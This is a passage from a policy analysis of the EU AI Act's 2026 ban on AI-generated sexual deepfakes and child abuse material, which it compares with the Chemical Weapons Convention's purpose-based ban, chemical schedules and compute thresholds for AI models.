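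Both positions started with a capability-based definition. The law firm Lewis Silkin's comparison, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes them as targeting systems capable of generating realistic, sexually explicit images or videos of identifiable people without their consent. Both exempted systems with effective safeguards. Only the Council's text expressly covered child sexual abuse material.

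This table compares what each wording would probably have banned a provider from releasing.

| System | Spain | France | Council and Parliament, March | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same app, with every picture stamped as fake | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General image model without filters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| General image model with good filters | Doubtful | No | No | No |
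| Tool for faking photographs of real people in hospital | Yes, if significant harm is likely | No | No | No |
| Tool made for child abuse images that show no real child | No | Yes | Council yes, Parliament not expressly | Yes |

Negotiators reached a deal overnight on 6–7 May. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), a Spanish government announcement, presents it as Spain's amendment, supported by France. The wording owes at least as much to France and the March texts as to Spain. One part of the deal covers systems made for the purpose and is close to the French proposal. Another covers systems that foreseeably produce the material and lack safeguards. The final article doesn't use Spain's "false appearance" or "otherwise private contexts", and doesn't require proof of significant harm in each case.

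The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) contains the compromise as it stood in May. The recitals changed little after that, but one correction matters to hospitals. Stray punctuation in the May version left it unclear whether medical simulations were lawful only with the patient's consent. The published version lists them as examples of consensual use and separately covers emergencies, where the patient can't consent.

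Parliament approved the whole package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

### What counts as forbidden material

The European Union's amending regulation inserts two points into Article 5(1). One of them, point (ba), covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must be given for that particular generation or manipulation, so a model who agreed to a nude photo shoot has not agreed to let someone alter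 the pictures with AI.

Under Recital 12, content is "realistic" if the person looks or sounds credible, even if the scene does not. A lifelike nude of a neighbour standing on the moon would therefore count, but cartoonish or physically impossible bodies would not. The ban also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it does not cover an image editor that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini, even if the result is unwelcome.

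Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate picture is not "manipulation" if the edit neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity. Someone can therefore change the background or brighten the picture without breaching point (ba).

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It has no consent exception and doesn't require an identifiable child. It exempts only conduct that national law permits through a "without right" defence. Recital 13's examples are police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

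### Paragraph 1a: providers and deployers

Paragraph 1a narrows points (ba) and (bb), which might otherwise seem to ban every system that ever produces such material. Releasing a system that produces it breaches the ban in only two situations.

In the intended-purpose limb, producing the material is what the provider means the system to do.

The foreseeability limb applies whatever the provider intended. A regulator has to establish all of the following:

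1. Something about the system (its design, training, architecture, capabilities or the functions it offers users) makes the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
2. The output is reproducible, so users can get it again and it isn't a freak result.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification of the system.
4. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

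Under this part of the ban, a model's capability matters only as evidence that a result was foreseeable. A company with good safeguards complies even if its model is highly capable, while a company with no safeguards may break the rule with a mediocre model. The provider also needs both kinds of safeguard, so a good filter is not enough if the company ignores reports that users have bypassed it.

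The rule for deployers is narrower. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, deployers breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. An advertising agency that makes car advertisements with a poorly filtered image model does not breach the ban, and neither does a user who asks for a beach portrait and unexpectedly gets a nude one.

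This split makes sense because providers and users know and control different things. A provider can't know what each of its million users wants, but it can predict that some will try to make nude images of strangers, and it can build filters to block them. A user can't inspect the filters but knows what picture they are asking for. A foreseeability test for users would make every customer responsible for checking the software's safety.

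The amendment also does not restrict development. Under recital 12, a company may build and train a system that can generate nude images, because the prohibition on providers applies only once they place the system on the market or put it into service. Engineers can test whether safeguards work only on a system that would produce prohibited images without them.

### Four cases

#### A dedicated nudification app

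The app's advertisements invite customers to upload a photograph and "see anyone naked". The app therefore breaches the intended-purpose part of the ban as soon as the provider releases it in the EU, even if the provider adds a filter that blocks photographs of celebrities.

A more cautious provider might call the same product a "fashion editor" and never mention nudity. A regulator could point to a button that removes clothing as evidence of the real purpose. If that argument failed, the foreseeability part of the ban would apply, since the button makes the result foreseeable and easy to repeat.

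A third provider might sell the app to adult performers who want to make pictures of themselves. That can be lawful, but under recital 12 the app should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the user promises that everyone agreed would hardly be reliable, but matching the face in the photograph to a live video of the person giving consent might be.

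#### A general image model with filters

Here the provider runs a general image service on its own computers. It didn't build the service for abuse, but abusive requests are foreseeable and the underlying model could probably fulfil them, so whether the provider breaches the ban depends on its safeguards. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the deal would make developers directly responsible if their systems were used to create non-consensual nudes. The final text is milder, because a provider with adequate safeguards doesn't breach the ban if one of them fails.

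Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening users' requests, checking generated images before showing them, detecting and restricting abusive accounts, and acting on complaints. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

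"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. If users sent a service 10,000 undressing requests a day and its filters stopped 99.9 per cent of them, ten pictures would still get through each day, or 3,650 a year. If each request independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, someone who tried 1,000 phrasings would have a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one picture. If the service suspended accounts after ten such attempts, the chance per account would fall to about 1 per cent. A regulator that looked only at the filter's success rate would miss most of the difference between a service that suspends accounts and one that does not.

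Because of the duty to correct misuse, a service can also fall out of compliance without any change to its software. If a journalist shows the company that one phrase reliably bypasses the filter, and the company does nothing for three months, it no longer has an adequate way to correct reported misuse.

#### The same model, released openly and altered by others

If the company publishes the model and the software to run it for anyone to download, it can still clean the training data and train the model to refuse, but it can't monitor requests, suspend accounts, or repair copies already on other people's computers. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 5, so the company still has to comply with the ban.

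Under Recital 12, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and the recital cites open-source releases as an example. For a published model, that might mean correcting the next version, removing the faulty one from the provider's page and warning the sites that host copies.

The phrase "significant technical modification" determines how far the original provider must plan for tampering. If the only safeguard is a separate filter that users can switch off by deleting one line of code, the provider has probably breached the ban, because such tampering is foreseeable and takes almost no skill. If somebody retrains the model on thousands of nude photographs, the original provider has probably not breached it. Anyone who then offers the altered version to the public as a nudification tool is also a provider, and breaches the part of the ban that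 covers intended purpose.

The hard case lies between these two. An enthusiast spends weeks making a small add-on that restores the model's ability to undress people, and others download and install it with two clicks. The text doesn't specify whether the effort that counts is the enthusiast's, which was significant, or each user's, which is trivial. Blaming the company for an add-on that appeared a year after release would be harsh, but less so if similar add-ons had appeared within days of the release of each of its earlier models.

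Article 5's bans apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model alone as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company that published only the weights could therefore also argue that it had released no system. Whoever added the interface would then be the first provider with a duty to comply.

#### A user who defeats the filters

A user keeps rephrasing his requests until the filtered service gives him a nude picture of his former girlfriend. If he counts as a deployer, he has breached the ban, because recital 12 expressly includes people who circumvent safeguards or misuse lawful systems. He probably does count as one, even though he acted at home, if making the picture is a crime where he lives. Either way, he may be prosecuted under other law.

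Whether the provider complied depends on how the user got around the filter. Under Recital 12, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and rephrasing a request is the most foreseeable kind. If the user succeeded in an evening because the filter only checked for the word "naked", the provider's safeguards fall short of that standard. If the user found a new trick that had defeated every comparable filter on the market, the provider probably complied up to that point, but must address the trick once it learns of it.

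### Objections about open models

AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but feared that a careless version would damage open-source AI. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted liability to pass to whoever removes the safeguards, and they didn't want the law to ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. The final text includes most of this, along with the strict definition of consent they asked for and the exclusion of people who don't exist. It doesn't include their proposal to require apps to obtain consent for almost any edited picture of a real person, clothed or not.

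Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, worry instead that the ban will do too little about open models. They searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography on these sites. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. This is a broad measure, since only eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were live on a site. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside links to nudification tools.

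They want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. Gateway sites seem to be a gap in the ban, because a page of links doesn't itself generate or manipulate anything. A platform law is better suited to dealing with them than Article 5. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question app stores, Google Search and Meta about the availability of nudification apps.

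AlgorithmWatch and Shultz and colleagues have conflicting positions on open models, and no wording could fully satisfy both. A strict duty to correct misuse would make it nearly impossible to release image models openly, while a lenient one would leave victims exposed to misuse of every copy. The final text is lenient after release and puts more weight on what the company did beforehand. That seems the better choice for image models, since capable ones are already freely available and stopping new releases would not remove existing copies.

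### Objections about haste

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms are serious but calls the prohibitions rushed. Article 112 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, and EDRi thinks any addition should have gone through that process. Recital 10 refers to Article 112 but doesn't explain why legislators skipped the review.

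Less than 13 weeks passed between the working document of 11 February and the deal in May, which is very fast for a prohibition with such large fines. But the drafts improved in that time, gaining an exception for safeguards, separate rules for providers and deployers, and limits on what counts as realistic. A review would have had to end in a new legislative proposal, so waiting for one could easily have added a year or more. Finland's fear of delay was nearly justified, since the package entered into force only six days before the August deadline.

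The timing of the guidance is the stronger evidence of haste. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on 2 December 2026, the day companies had to start complying, and the Commission will take comments on them until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to choose their safeguards before they could read even draft guidance.

EDRi also points out that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. Because the ban applies to the European market, a developer in Lyon could sell a nudification app only to customers abroad, who could use it on photographs of anyone, including Europeans. Recital 12's protection for development does not prevent this. An export ban would fit the purpose of the prohibition and not need a new definition.

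### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked legislators to define clearly when an image system falls under the ban. The words "reasonable and adequate" don't make this clear on their own. The amendment's article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but its recital accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so a victim's lawyer would rely on the article and a provider's lawyer on the recital.

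The test is more concrete than those words suggest. The list of measures in recital 12 gives a company something to check its product against, and "demonstrably" means it should keep test results. The comparison with the state of the art gives regulators a benchmark that rises as filters improve, but it also disadvantages small developers, who can't afford the largest companies' filters. The requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system offers them some relief, but nobody yet knows how much.

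The draft guidelines are the obvious place to resolve these doubts. They explain how the bans apply and complement the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the original prohibitions. The most useful additions would be a standard set of test requests, an acceptable failure rate and a deadline for acting on reports. Like the earlier guidelines, the draft guidelines can't bind the courts, but it would be hard to fine a provider for negligence if it had followed them.

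Hindsight may be a bigger danger than vagueness, because an abuse that has made the news tends to look as though anyone could have foreseen it. A regulator can guard against this by judging foreseeability from what the provider knew, or could have found out by testing, before the abuse became public. This is fairly easy for undressing requests, because after Grok no image company can claim to be unaware of the problem.

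### Could the same wording cover worse harms?

Sexual images are unusually well suited to this kind of ban. A tester can send a system thousands of requests, look at the pictures and count the failures in an afternoon. Testing whether a model would help an amateur make a nerve agent takes much longer, and two competent teams may disagree about the result. A regulator would struggle to show that such help was "reproducible" in the sense of paragraph 1a.

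Relying on a duty to correct misuse also makes sense only if the first failures are survivable. When a provider blocks a trick after it has harmed a hundred people, the fix protects future victims but comes too late for those hundred. That delay is tolerable for image software, but it would be reckless for engineered pathogens, where the first failure could kill thousands of people before anyone reported it. For harms of that kind, a legislature using the foreseeability test would have to require proof of adequate safeguards before release, instead of leaving regulators to look for their absence afterwards.

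## The case for combining a broad ban with a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses purpose to define what is forbidden and lists to define what member states must declare and open to inspection. An AI law could likewise forbid using AI for a harmful purpose, regardless of the model's size, and use compute thresholds or capability tests only to choose which developers to monitor.

Combining a broad ban with a list is attractive because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A ban based on purpose covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't use it to decide which factories to visit. A list helps them plan visits, and its gaps matter less if the ban covers whatever the list omits.

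### What the Schedules do

The United Kingdom's paper *The Comprehensive Nature of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) explained the design to other member states. To be fully confident that nobody was cheating, the OPCW would have had to check every plant able to make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. The negotiators thought this would be an unacceptable burden on the OPCW, governments and industry, so they chose the chemicals that most deserved scrutiny and put them in three Schedules.

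| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Examples | What has to be declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developed or used as a weapon, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Nearly all production, apart from laboratory amounts under 100 grams a year |
| 2 | A significant risk, with limited commercial use | Amiton, BZ | Plants handling more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
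| 3 | A risk, but industry makes it in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |

Whether a chemical goes on a list depends only partly on how dangerous it is. Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), large-scale commercial production for peaceful purposes counts against putting a chemical in Schedule 2, however toxic it is.

Member states must also declare some plants that make no listed chemicals. These include sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, and plants that make more than 30 tonnes of an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Those elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, so a plant that handles such chemicals might be easier to convert to weapons production.

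The broad ban and the list apply independently, as phosgene shows. Factories use it to make plastics, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. If one factory makes 20 tonnes a year for plastics and another makes 50, both are lawful, but only the second is above the declaration threshold. A cult that makes 5 kilograms to release in a railway station has made a chemical weapon, even though that amount is far below the threshold.

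Schedule 1 doesn't fit this division. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This rules out ordinary industrial use, which is permitted for other chemicals. The negotiators were willing to let a list forbid uses when the chemicals on it had almost no innocent ones.

### The mistake about chlorine

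A chemical on no Schedule can still be unlawful as a weapon, though people often assume otherwise. The question came up repeatedly after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, because chlorine isn't listed. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a specialist arms-control blog, explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it to harm people or animals.

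The post also explains that chlorine is unlisted because the world produces more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much for inspectors to follow, and because no negotiator expected anyone to use it as a weapon again after the First World War. These reasons for not monitoring chlorine have no bearing on whether a government may use it as a weapon. According to the annex that contains them, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine on Douma.

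A listed chemical can still be legal. Companies make phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in bulk every day and declare them as a routine part of business.

### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The closest counterpart in AI law is the EU's regime for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must show why the extra duties should not apply. When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the duties apply.

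A company that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a system that only translates could first argue that the system isn't general-purpose. If that failed, it could present test results showing that the system can't write malicious software or plan an attack. A chemical company can't make arguments like these, because it must declare a plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene no matter how safely it runs the plant.

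The Commission can also act in the other direction. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, it can designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact to those above the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII sets out what it must take into account. The annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, starts with measures of size, namely the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The later criteria are:

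- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- its number of registered end users

Designation could correct some errors of a compute threshold. For example, the 400-billion-parameter model that uses only 40 billion parameters per token falls below the threshold. If it matched the leading models on benchmarks and 15,000 European businesses used it, the Commission would have a good case for designating it. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons".

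The system is still new. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

### What is missing behind the threshold

The AI Act resembles the chemical treaty only in its compute threshold, because it has no general ban on harmful purposes behind that threshold. Article 5 prohibits ten named practices, which do not include helping someone make a nerve agent or shut down a power grid. The 2026 amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, added two practices to the list but no broader rule.

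Suppose a company trains a small model to break into hospital computers and sells it to criminals. The model is thousands of times too small to meet the threshold. The Commission can't designate it either, because it does only one thing and so isn't a general-purpose model. No entry in Article 5 covers it. The AI Act therefore wouldn't restrict the company, even though it built the model to do harm.

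Parts of a broad ban already exist in criminal law. An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to make it a crime to sell programs designed mainly for attacking computer systems, if the seller intends that use. A customer who used AI to design a poison for an attack could be prosecuted under the national laws that implement weapons treaties. Police, rather than the officials who monitor AI models, enforce these laws.

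That arrangement relies more on the compute threshold than the chemical weapons ban relies on its Schedules. The OPCW doesn't monitor a poison that is missing from the Schedules, but the poison is still illegal as a weapon. If a dangerous model falls below the EU's threshold and nobody designates it, its developer has none of the duties for systemic risk and, without criminal intent, may be breaking no law.

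A legislature that has only a list could add a broad ban in one sentence: "No one may develop, supply or use an AI system in order to kill or injure people on a large scale, or to disable services on which their lives depend." This ban would overlap with criminal law, but it could let an AI regulator order a provider to cut off a customer before the police had enough evidence for a trial. It would not cover a developer who is merely careless.

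### Weaponization with "or" and with "and"

Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponization would also cover the careless developer, because either intentional use or immediate capability is enough. It covers physical harm, digital harm such as destroying data, and psychological harm such as propaganda on a scale designed to incite violence. A system can also count if it materially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

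Gupta and Reddie say the first half of the definition, which concerns the actor's intent, distinguishes a terrorist group from a researcher who legitimately studies toxicology. The second half covers cases that a test of intent would miss, since a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended.

Unfortunately, the second half also applies to the toxicologist. The drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used could propose thousands of likely poisons once they changed its search target. Because of the "or", that model counts as weaponized even while its owners are using it to look for asthma drugs.

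Gupta and Reddie do limit the second half to harm that is immediate or "achievable with low-resource modifications", so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets falls outside it. This limit doesn't help the drug-discovery company, which needed only a small change, and it may not protect every crop-monitoring company either. Someone with a few thousand labelled photographs of tanks could probably retrain a small image detector in a day on one rented chip, and it is unclear whether that counts as "low-resource".

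They call this an "intent-and-capability" definition, and their closing advice also joins the two with "and". If the definition itself required both, a system would be weaponized only if someone meant to cause harm with it and it could cause that harm.

The number of systems a ban covers can depend heavily on whether it joins its capability and purpose tests with "or" or "and". Suppose that, of 10,000 AI systems, 200 have a dangerous immediate capability, people are using 12 with harmful intent, and 8 are in both groups. The "or" version covers 200 + 12 − 8 = 204 systems, including 192 that nobody is using with harmful intent. The "and" version covers only 8. It misses the four systems that people are using with harmful intent but that are too weak to be dangerous, and the 192 capable systems that a thief or a future customer might misuse.

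The chemical treaty is closer to "and", except that the holder of a toxic chemical needs a permitted purpose, so nobody has to prove a plan of attack. An AI version might forbid systems able to design mass-casualty weapons unless the holder has a peaceful purpose that fits the system and the people who can use it. A drug company would pass, but a man who had trained a model on nerve-agent data and could give no peaceful reason would fail, even if investigators never found a target.

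Whether a definition joins purpose and capability with "or" or "and" matters less if the two halves have different consequences. Gupta and Reddie mainly want to use their definition for testing and for setting export-control and disclosure thresholds, so it would largely serve as a trigger for oversight. An overly broad trigger would subject the drug company to some tests and paperwork, whereas a prohibition with the same wording could close it down. A two-layer law would therefore prohibit the harmful purpose and require monitoring of the capability.

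| Case | "Or" definition | "And" definition | Two-layer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists design a poison with a capable model | Weaponized | Weaponized | Forbidden and watched |
| Terrorists try the same with a model too weak to help | Probably weaponized | Not weaponized | Forbidden but not watched |
| Drug company's model that could design poisons | Weaponized | Not weaponized | Lawful but watched |
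| Capable general-purpose model released without safeguards | Weaponized | Not weaponized | Lawful but watched |
| Crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining | Not weaponized | Not weaponized | Lawful and not watched |

The two-layer law works worst for models released without safeguards. Watching such a model would reveal the danger but wouldn't stop the release. The law would have to attach a duty to the watch list, such as a requirement to show adequate safeguards before release.

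### Unlisted goods and known end uses

Export controls already combine a list with a purpose test. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, exporters need a licence for items on a technical list. They also need one for unlisted dual-use items if the authorities tell them that the items are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If an exporter knows of such a use, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. American rules forbid exporting even unlisted goods without a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer will do so, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask.

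Lawyers call these catch-all clauses. They would suit companies that sell access to AI models, because a provider whose model is below every threshold may still read a message in which a customer explains what they want the model for. The clause would require the provider to refuse or report that customer, but not to investigate its other customers.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, looks at a related combination. It compares broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Specific rules provide more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and probably moving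 towards rules as knowledge improves.

This supports having a broad layer early on, when nobody yet knows what to list, but the design differs somewhat from the chemical treaty's. The principles are duties of care for developers, which a well-meaning company can breach, while the treaty's ban depends on how someone intends to use a chemical. The treaty's negotiators also never meant the lists to replace the ban as knowledge improved.

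### When people take the list for the whole rule

The main worry about combining a broad ban with a list is that officials will, in practice, mainly enforce the list. They have forms, thresholds and inspection schedules for what is listed, but only a general statement of purpose for everything else. Perry Robinson warned of this in 2000, when OPCW staff were monitoring 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals out of countless toxic ones. He feared that a crisis would reveal "its inspectorate blind to chemicals not expressly on its control lists", and compared this to nuclear inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991.

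The early record of national laws was poor. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that only 42 member states, or 28 per cent, had laws covering all the key areas. Of the 86 states that answered an OPCW survey, 11 had no law enforcing any of the treaty's basic prohibitions. Britain's paper from the same year insisted that national laws must cover more than the listed chemicals, which suggests that some disagreed.

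Some states may find the confusion convenient. The Trench observes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in disputes about chlorine. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022), a former OPCW official, was worried enough to recommend that the treaty's 2023 review conference reaffirm the criterion, but the conference ended without agreeing on a final document. Kelle also points out that officials without training in chemistry may struggle to tell whether a chemical is listed at all.

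But the figures in OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) don't suggest that the lists have displaced the ban in national law. The figures cover what member states report having fully put into their laws.

| National law contains | States in 2013 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of chemical weapons | 123 | 148 |
| Definition of permitted purposes | 96 | 139 |
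| Reporting of transfers, Schedule 1 | 103 | 136 |
| Reporting of transfers, Schedule 2 | 98 | 133 |
| Reporting of transfers, Schedule 3 | 98 | 134 |

By 2025, more of the 193 member states had the broad definition than had the reporting rules that depend on the lists. The OPCW knew of only 82 that had applied the latest changes to Schedule 1. The broad definition is meant to cover this gap, so a newly listed nerve agent is still illegal as a weapon in a country that has the definition but an outdated list. The list-based rules also had gaps in 2003, when only 57 of the 86 states in Sims's figures were enforcing a required check on exports of Schedule 3 chemicals.

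These are governments' own reports, and having a definition in law doesn't prove that anyone enforces it. Later events give some further support. When someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, the nerve agent was not on any Schedule. Britain and 44 other states nevertheless used the treaty's formal procedure to demand answers from Russia in early October 2021, and 55 states repeated the demand at the end of November. Russia sent a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address the questions.

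Governments apply the ban to unlisted chemicals, but mostly after someone has used one. The treaty lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, whether or not it has listed chemicals, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Unlike routine inspections, which officials must carry out, a challenge inspection requires a government willing to accuse another.

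An AI law that combines a broad ban with a list would need someone whose regular job is to enforce the broad ban. A legislature could give the regulator dedicated staff for cases below the list's thresholds and the power to open those cases without a complaint. It could also require the regulator to publish the number of such cases it examined each year, which would make it easier to notice an omission like the one Perry Robinson found in Britain's report for 1998.

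## Which definitions go out of date first

Supporters of purpose-based definitions expect them to outlast changes in technology and lists to fall behind. Perry Robinson made that argument about chemical weapons in 2000. Since then, lists have mostly fallen behind as he expected, and so have compute thresholds. But Article 5 of the EU AI Act suggests that naming purposes is not always enough to keep a definition current.

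### The Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied decades earlier, and it was not on the Schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes the change to the Schedules that followed as the first modification ever made to the treaty, which took effect in 1997.

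| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 4 April 2018 | Guatemala is the first member state to raise the possibility of changing the Schedules |
| 30 June 2018 | A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, leads to a death |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands make a formal proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council backs it |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends the proposal to the full Conference |
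| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts it, along with most of a rival Russian proposal |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect |

The process took 27 months, including more than seven before any state made a formal proposal. According to Kelle, some governments had called on the OPCW's staff to prepare a change without fully realising that a member state had to request it. Negotiation took another 13 months. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that the last 180 days were a compulsory waiting period. States that already had an undeclared laboratory working with the new chemicals, and planned to continue, then had until 2 October 2020 to declare it.

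The ban itself applied throughout. The poison used on Skripal on 4 March 2018 was a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion because whoever held it intended to kill him with it. For the next 27 months, the treaty lacked only a duty to declare work on these chemicals and open it to routine inspection.

The negotiators tried to avoid having to repeat the exercise. The proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands described whole families of molecules. Kelle gives an estimate of about 300 billion possible structures, leaving out some variations that would make the number unlimited. Russia preferred much narrower entries and complained that the broad ones might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. 74 days after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that still wasn't on them. OPCW (2020) reported that the agent shared features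 with chemicals in two of the new entries. So even an entry that covers hundreds of billions of molecules, some of them probably not very dangerous, can miss the next one that somebody uses.

### Lists and AI-assisted design

A delay of 27 months matters more if new poisons appear more often. Jogalekar (2025) argues in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that AI will make them appear more often. The Schedules describe chemicals by their structure, but a poison is deadly because of what it does in the body, and software can now search for different structures that do the same thing. Governments extend the lists by consensus, often after some evidence of harm has already emerged. Jogalekar instead wants "living lists" that the OPCW would keep extending using similar software, judging chemicals by their biological effects before their structure.

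He seems right about the lists, but his argument doesn't weaken the ban, because the treaty already defines a toxic chemical by its action on life processes, regardless of its structure.

The remedy is more doubtful, because a customs officer can compare the name on a drum with a list but can't tell from the label how the contents act on the body. Some pesticides and medicines also act in a similar way to nerve agents, so a list based on effects would cover a good deal of ordinary industry. That might be acceptable if listing only led to closer scrutiny, but it would be a poor way to decide what to forbid. Jogalekar is also fairly cautious about the size of the danger, and expects these tools to make nerve agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable".

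### How fast a compute threshold ages

The cost of running an AI model that can do a given task is falling quickly, and so is the amount of computing needed to train such a model. People often confuse the two.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of running AI is falling. The study, done for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

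The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After setting aside competition and cheaper chips, it estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about 3-fold a year.

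A compute threshold doesn't depend on these prices. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP stays above the EU's threshold however cheap it becomes to run. But prices affect how many people can misuse it. If a harmful project needs $10,000 of model use today and prices fell 13-fold each year, the same project would need about $770 in one year and $59 in two.

The compute threshold itself goes out of date as better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this requirement falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates of efficiency gains, all around 3-fold or 4-fold a year. A much higher estimate comes from MIRI, whose researchers drafted the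 treaty with a compute cap. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability and estimates a fall of about 60-fold a year, although that figure depends on subjective weights.

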